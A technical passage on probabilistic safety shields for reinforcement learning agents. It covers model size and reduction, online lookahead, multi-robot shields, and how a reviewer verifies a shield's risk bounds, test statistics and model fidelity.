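The next table gives the number of states if the model records every position and whose turn it is. The memory estimate assumes five actions per state, two outcomes per action, and 16 bytes per outcome.

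| Movers, including the robot | Joint positions | States | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,816 | 21,632 | 3.5 MB |
| 3 | 1,124,864 | 3,374,592 | 540 MB |
| 4 | 116,985,856 | 467,943,424 | 75 GB |

Tempest keeps an explicit list of all states and transitions, so its memory use grows in the same way. Tracking speeds, loads or how often a vehicle has advanced would multiply these numbers again.

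The experiments on shields and related methods have used much smaller models than the one with three movers:

| Method | States in one of the larger tests |
|---|---|
| Shield built from logged episodes | about 87,000 |
| Permissive set of actions for a game | 96,666 |
| Risk-budget shield for an MDP | more than 100,000 |
| Tempest's warehouse shields | 186,624 |
| Widest-path solver, for the risk at the start only | 807,521 |

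Researchers chose to test these sizes, but larger models could be solved with more time and a larger computer. At 100 million outcomes per second, one round of value iteration with four movers takes 47 seconds, so a hundred rounds take about 80 minutes. Adding a fifth mover would require about 10 terabytes of memory.

The finished shield is much smaller than the model. It needs entries only for the states in which the robot moves, and with a fixed threshold, one bit per action is enough. For four movers, the shield takes about 73 MB, which fits on almost any robot, so the difficulty is in the one-time computation.

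### Merging states

Some reductions shrink the model without changing the risks. If three forklifts are identical and the adversary chooses the order in which they move, there is no need to track which forklift is on which tile. This cuts the number of joint positions from 117 million to about 20 million.

Larger reductions in model size usually make the computed risks less precise. Merging the tiles into blocks of four leaves 26 blocks and 456,976 joint positions for four movers. As with rounded sensor readings, the model must allow for the worst case, so it lets the adversary choose which tile of a block the robot is on. Averaging over the tiles instead loses the guarantee. For example, if the robot slides off the loading dock with probability 0.1 from the two tiles of a block at the dock's edge and never from the other two, the average is 0.05, which is half the true risk for a robot at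 the edge.

Letting the adversary choose the tile can make the computed risks far too high, because it may choose again at every step. It can keep a robot that is driving away from the edge on the worst tile of its block indefinitely. The engineer can prevent this with smaller blocks near dangerous places, or with a counter that forces the robot into the next block after two moves in the same direction. Both bring back some of the states that merging removed.

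### Computing risks during the run

The shield can also compute risks only for the states that the agent could reach in the near future. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* analyses the actions in these states while the agent is on its way to its next decision, so the results are ready when it arrives.

A short lookahead greatly reduces the number of joint positions the program has to consider. In three moves, a vehicle on an open floor can reach at most 25 tiles, including its own. With four movers and twelve moves in total, there are at most $25^4=390{,}625$ joint positions to consider, about 0.3% of the full number. The program can also leave out any forklift that is too far away to reach the robot within that time, without changing the twelve-move risk.

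But the shield then accounts only for the risk over the next twelve moves. It can let the robot drive into a dead end if the crash comes on the thirteenth. Ten steps were too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. The shield also needs a fallback action in case the computation isn't finished when the robot has to act, and on a slippery floor even stopping may carry some risk.

Combining the lookahead with a rough safe bound can restore a guarantee for the whole run. Before the run, the engineer computes an inductive upper bound $u$ on the risks, for example from a model with merged tiles. During the run, the program looks a few steps ahead and uses $u$, instead of 0, for the states where the lookahead ends. Applying the risk equations to an inductive upper bound gives another one that is at least as tight. At the crossing, the earlier guess of 0.05 at $s_0$ and 0.15 at both $v$ and $s_1$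 improves as follows:

| Steps of lookahead | $s_0$ | $v$ (risk of crossing) | $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

A shield with a risk budget can use these numbers directly if it uses the same lookahead at every decision. If the lookahead is shorter at the next decision, the bound at the next state might exceed the budget already assigned to it.

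### Exploring only part of the model

Simulation-guided value iteration can avoid building most of a model, but a shield based on it would block almost everything outside the explored part because the upper bounds there are still 1.

That is less of a problem if the shield also keeps the run inside the explored part. Suppose the program has explored a set of states and found, for each state, an action that has only a small probability of leaving the set, whatever the adversary does. The shield can treat leaving as a crash and restrict the robot to actions that the remaining risk budget allows. At the crossing, a shield that permits only going around never needs the risks at $v$ or $s_1$.

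The program still has to explore every move the adversary can make in these states, including moves that never occurred in simulation, because missing one can invalidate the bound. The savings therefore come mainly from restricting the robot's own moves. If the robot keeps to three aisles, the program can leave out all the states in which the robot is elsewhere, but not those in which the forklifts are elsewhere.

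### Storing states as formulas

A symbolic method stores a set of states as a formula instead of a list. The usual data structure is a *decision diagram*, a flowchart that tests one binary digit at a time and stores identical parts only once. Seven binary digits are enough to number 104 tiles. The condition "the robot and the forklift are on the same tile" covers 104 pairs of positions, but a diagram that compares the two tile numbers digit by digit needs only 23 nodes. If the diagram tests all the robot's digits before the forklift's, it needs 383 nodes, because it must keep a separate branch for each robot position. The order of the tests can therefore determine whether the symbolic method saves memory.

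The diagram represents the same model, so the guarantee is no weaker. It works best for classical shields, where each state is either inside or outside the winning region. Probabilistic shields need a risk value for every state. If thousands of states have slightly different risks, the diagram has to store them separately and may be larger than a plain list. Rounding all the risks up to the nearest 0.01 would make more of them equal, but the rounded values may fail the one-step test for inductive upper bounds, so the engineer has to check them again.

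### Separate shields for several vehicles

With three forklifts, an engineer might compute three small shields, each for the robot and one forklift. The model for each shield has 10,816 joint positions, compared with 117 million for the full model. If the robot's policy keeps the probability of hitting each forklift at or below 0.02, the probability of hitting at least one of them is at most 0.06.

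The safest actions for different forklifts can conflict. Suppose the robot is in a narrow aisle with a forklift approaching from each end. The shield for the left forklift computes a risk of 0 because the robot can retreat to the right, and the shield for the right forklift computes 0 because the robot can retreat to the left. Each shield is correct for its own model, but no action satisfies both, so the adversary can force a crash. The sum of 0.06 is a guarantee only if the robot can always find an action that all three shields allow, and checking this may require the large model that the engineer wanted to avoid.

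If the other vehicles are robots with their own shields, the engineer can model each robot separately by having them all follow agreed rules. For example, each robot reserves its next tile and never enters a tile that another robot has reserved. The model for one robot then needs only its own tile and a record of which of the four neighbouring tiles others have reserved, which gives $104\times 16=1{,}664$ combinations. In this model, an adversary chooses the other robots' reservations within the agreed rules.

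Suppose each of four shields ensures that its robot keeps its promise for a whole shift with probability at least 0.99, provided that the other robots keep theirs. These guarantees depend on one another, but we can combine them by considering the first broken promise. Until then, every robot has behaved as the other models assume, so each robot has a probability of at most 0.01 of being the first to break its promise. The probability that any promise is broken during the shift is therefore at most 0.04.

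The same adversary can reserve all four tiles around a robot and never release them. The robot is then safe but can't deliver anything. Two shielded robots that meet in a narrow aisle may also block each other for the rest of the shift.

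## Checking a finished shield

A shield's reviewer usually receives the model, the results of some test runs, and either a table of allowed actions or a program that computes them. Engineers may later retrain or replace the agent, so the reviewer should first check the shield without relying on any particular agent.

### Treating the agent as hostile

In this check, the agent works with the adversary to cause a crash and may take any action the shield allows. If the highest total risk they can reach stays within the limit, no shielded agent can exceed the limit in the model.

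For a shield without memory, this is the same MDP calculation as for a multi-strategy. At the crossing, a threshold shield set to 0.11 blocks only accelerating. The reviewer removes that action from the PRISM-games file and runs the query

```
<<robot,vehicle>> Pmax=? [ F "crash" ]
```

The result is 1, because the robot and the vehicle can repeat crossing, advancing and braking until there is a crash. The same check on other shields gives:

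| Shield | Allowed at $s_0$ | Allowed at $s_1$ | Highest total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | both actions | both actions | 1 |
| Threshold 0.11 | both actions | brake | 1 |
| Threshold 0.05 | go around | brake (fallback) | 0.01 |
| Risk budget 0.11 | depends on the budget | depends on the budget | 0.11 |

By this measure, the threshold shield set to 0.11 is no better than no shield. The one set to 0.05 passes, although threshold shields in general don't limit total risk. The reviewer has to include fallback and replacement actions in the model, since the agent can take them.

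A solver that approaches the risk from below may stop early and make a shield look safer than it is. A reviewer can avoid this problem by asking the supplier for an upper bound on the risk at every state and checking those bounds with the one-step test for every allowed action. For the table that allows both actions at $s_0$ but only accelerating at $s_1$, a bound of 0.3 at $s_0$, $v$ and $s_1$ passes the test, so a few lines of arithmetic prove that the total risk is at most 0.3.

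A budget shield has infinitely many possible budgets, so a program can't list all its states. But the budget is the upper bound, because every accepted proposal satisfies the budget inequality, which is the one-step test. A hostile robot can reach exactly 0.11 by crossing, then accelerating with probability 0.005 and otherwise braking, then going around.

The reviewer still has to check that the software enforces the inequality. A small separate program can recheck it for every logged decision. Rounding also matters, because rounding the budget up by one millionth at each decision can add 0.01 to the total risk over 10,000 decisions.

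Heck and colleagues' method for building shields from logged episodes already includes this check. The time it takes grows in proportion to the number of stored choices and the length of the longest history. Their optimistic shield usually cannot be checked exactly, because the program would have to follow every path for as long as the incurred risk stays within the allowance.

### Checking one trained policy

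A shield that fails the hostile check may still be acceptable with a particular agent. To check this, the reviewer fixes the agent's policy, including any random choices, and solves for the worst-case adversary. Only the adversary has decisions left, so the model is again an MDP.

Suppose a trained robot under the 0.11 threshold shield crosses with probability 0.2 each time it reaches $s_0$, otherwise goes around, and always brakes at $s_1$. The worst vehicle always advances, so the robot's total risk $x$ satisfies

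$$x=0.8\times 0.01+0.2\,(0.1+0.9\,x),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x\approx 0.034 .$$

With the shield, this robot meets the risk limit of 0.05, even though the shield's own highest risk is 1. The result applies only to the robot's current policy, so it no longer holds after any further training.

The failure probability under the same shield can differ greatly between agents. In the large drone model of Heck and colleagues, with a limit of 0.05, the failure probability under the threshold shield was 0 for the greedy agent, 0.014 for the timid agent, and 0.101, about twice the limit, for the agent that acted at random.

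The policy may also depend on something the model leaves out. For example, the robot might cross only when it carries a parcel for a particular customer. The reviewer can add the customer to the model, or let the adversary choose any action the policy would take for some customer. The second option needs fewer states but may overstate the risk.

### What test runs can add

If an agent fails with probability $q$ per run, it completes $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $q$ at which this drops to 0.05:

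$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran 45 episodes for each test. Even if no episode failed, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 6.4%, and that bound would apply to the average of three separately trained agents.

A test with 299 runs is also hard to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% bound, completes all 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. Allowing one failure while still supporting the 1% bound takes 473 runs. The reviewer has to choose the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will eventually accept a bad agent. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and take place under the conditions of later use, which isn't true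 of 299 runs on one dry morning.

These bounds apply only to the opponents in the test. For example, the robot that always crosses and brakes under the 0.11 threshold shield crashes in 2% of runs against a vehicle that always yields, but with probability 1 against a vehicle that always advances. More runs against the yielding vehicle would only measure the 2% more precisely.

One could test a fixed, memoryless policy against every deterministic, memoryless strategy of the adversary, since one of these strategies is the worst case. The crossing has only two. If the vehicle chose between two moves in each of 20 states, it would have 2^20 strategies, or about a million, and testing each with 299 runs would take about 314 million runs.

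Training an attacker is a less computationally demanding way to look for a harmful strategy. If the attacker causes significantly more failures than the limit allows, the reviewer can reject the agent. If it doesn't, a different attacker might still succeed, as Hsain and Almuhammadi point out.

Test runs are most useful for checking the model. The reviewer can take the adversary's worst-case strategy from the model checker, have a test driver or simulator carry it out, and compare the crash count with the prediction. For the robot that crosses with probability 0.2, the model predicts about 34 crashes in 1,000 runs against a vehicle that always advances. Seventy crashes would show that the model or the software is wrong.

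### Measuring what the shield costs

A shield that stops the robot from moving may pass every safety check, so the reviewer also needs to know how much it restricts the agent. The reviewer can measure the share of actions allowed in each state, or the share of the agent's proposals that the shield lets through. These measures can differ widely. The threshold shield set to 0.05 allows one of the two actions at $s_0$, but it lets through every proposal there from a robot that always goes around and none from a robot that always tries to cross.

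How often a shield intervenes doesn't show whether its interventions do any harm. In one of Pranger and colleagues' traffic-light experiments, shields that gave priority to buses made the buses wait less but traffic as a whole wait longer. A reviewer who checked only the buses' waiting times would have missed the overall increase.

Lost reward is the most direct measure, but a fair comparison is with the best safe policy. Suppose going around takes 60 seconds, crossing takes 20, and the other vehicles in practice always yield. With a limit of 0.05 on total risk, the shield with threshold 0.05 makes the robot go around every time, which takes 40 seconds longer than crossing. The best safe policy can cross with probability at most 0.404, because the limit must hold even if the other vehicle advances, so it takes about 44 seconds on average. The shield therefore accounts for 16 of the 40 extra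 seconds, and the safety limit accounts for the other 24.

### Safe networks that perform very differently

Hsain and Almuhammadi's network-defence study, published in June 2026, shows that a safety verdict can be a poor guide to performance. They compared five versions of their five-computer network, in all of which the defender can meet the safety requirement against every permitted attack. They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other, with a shield that kept the game within the winning region, and measured the average share of clean computers over the last 200 of 3,000 training episodes.

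In the table, *latitude* is the share of the defender's actions that the shield allows, averaged over the states that a shielded run can reach.

| Version | Winning region (states) | Latitude | Clean computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 23,730 | 0.718 | 53.9% |
| Many extra links | 23,310 | 0.707 | 22.7% |
| One shortcut removed | 23,858 | 0.733 | 80.7% |
| Unlimited "Destroy" moves | 20,526 | 0.463 | 47.5% |
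| Only two computers must keep running | 33,966 | 0.818 | 77.9% |

The network with extra links and the network with the shortcut removed have almost the same winning region and latitude, but the defender kept 22.7% of the computers clean in the first and 80.7% in the second. The extra links let an infection spread faster without giving the attacker access to any computer it couldn't reach before. The defender can still prevent a violation, partly because a compromised computer counts as running under the safety requirement, which allows four of the five computers to be compromised.

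Higher latitude can accompany a worse outcome. The defender has far more choice in the network with extra links than in the one with unlimited "Destroy" moves, yet fewer than half as many computers stayed clean in the network with extra links. Removing the shortcut raised the average latitude only because shielded runs no longer reached 80 of the more restricted states. No state gained an allowed action.

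The certificate covers every permitted attacker, but the clean shares come from ten training runs per network against attackers that learned by trial and error. Those shares might fall with a better attacker or rise with a better defender.

The game has no random transitions, so its shields are classical ones and the study can't show how well a shield limits a probability of failure. If isolating a computer failed 1% of the time, this analysis would have to treat it as something that could fail every time, and might then yield no safe defence. A stochastic version would need the hostile check on total risk instead of the winning region. The reviewer could still measure latitude and the share of clean computers in the same way.

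### Comparing the model with reality

All the calculations so far use the supplier's model. The reviewer can test the model by translating logs from the real system into model states and checking that the model contains every step. A single step missing from the model shows an error. For example, if the robot sets off around the crossing and the next log entry places it at $s_1$, either the model lacks a transition or the software has assigned the robot to the wrong state.

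An empty list of allowed actions is another warning sign, because it can't occur if the model is correct and the run starts in the winning region. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) tested classical shields in a driving simulator. With pedestrians near the road, the car occasionally entered states where the shield had no allowed action. The paper attributes this to discretisation errors. Its model placed cars at 2-metre intervals and advanced in half-second steps. A car coasting at 1 metre per second covers only half a metre per step, so some rounding error is unavoidable. The car never violated the safety requirement, perhaps because its brakes were deliberately modelled as weaker than they were.

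A model that is too coarse can also keep a shield from acting when it should. The traffic-light shields of Pranger and colleagues at first counted no more than three waiting cars per road, so they treated a queue of twelve the same as a queue of three. When the penalty for intervening was high, the apparent benefit of changing the lights did not outweigh it, and the shields let the queues grow. They began to intervene only after several updates had raised the maximum count.

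Missing adversary moves are harder to find, because logs contain only what drivers have already done. Omitting a move can lower the computed risks but never raise them. Suppose a vehicle can pretend to yield and then pull out, which causes a crash with probability 0.2. If the model omits this move, the budget shield set to 0.11 still lets the robot cross, even though the true total risk is 0.2. The reviewer should go through the list of moves with people who know the drivers, add any that seem possible, and repeat the check. Software such as Pranger and Könighofer's generates a readable model file, which a reviewer should read even though users don't have to.

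Delays have a similar effect. If the robot learns too late to brake that the vehicle has advanced, it has to accelerate through the crossing, and the risk of crossing is 0.3 instead of 0.109. The reviewer should measure the longest time between an event and the robot's response, because an average hides the dangerous cases.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues compute shields that allow for a known maximum delay. The shield stores the actions whose results it hasn't yet observed, and allows a new action only if it is safe in every state the system might now be in. In driving tests, longer delays made the shield brake earlier and for longer. For two cars at an intersection, computing the shield took 13 seconds with a delay of half a second and 167 seconds with a delay of one and a half seconds. The method also gives the longest delay under which each state remains safe, which the reviewer can compare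 with the measured delay. The method uses games without random events. A direct extension to a stochastic game would add the pending actions to the state, so with five actions and a delay of three steps, the model could have up to 125 times as many states.

Probabilities can drift after engineers build the model. If the model gives braking a crash probability of 0.1 and the latest 200 brakings include 32 crashes, the model is probably out of date, because 32 or more crashes would occur less than 1% of the time at the old rate. To test how much drift the shield tolerates, the reviewer can keep the shield's decisions fixed, change the probabilities in the model, and repeat the hostile check. If the crash probability of braking rises to 0.15, the highest total risk under the budget shield set to 0.11 is about 0.16. A shield that will run for years on a worn floor needs a larger margin.

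### What a stated guarantee must name

A guarantee should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the check. The table gives the entries for the budget shield at the crossing.

| Item | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the crossing game, with its crash probabilities | nobody can tell whether a second vehicle or a delay is included |
| Adversary's powers | may yield or advance, without limit | the figure may assume that a vehicle advances at most twice |
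| Horizon | the whole run, however long | a small risk over 20 steps can become a large one over a shift |
| Bound | a crash probability of at most 0.11 | there is no number to compare with the hostile check |
| Scope | the whole run, not each action separately | a threshold of 0.11 can permit a certain crash |
| Statistical confidence | none needed if the probabilities are exact; otherwise the confidence that all the intervals hold | the probabilities may come from 20 brakings |

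If the probabilities are estimated from data, the guarantee should also state which end of the probability intervals the shield uses. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose probability of leading to an unsafe state lies between 10% and 30%, with a threshold of 20%. A shield that uses the worst case, 30%, blocks this action, while one that uses the best case, 10%, allows it, even though both use the same data and confidence level.
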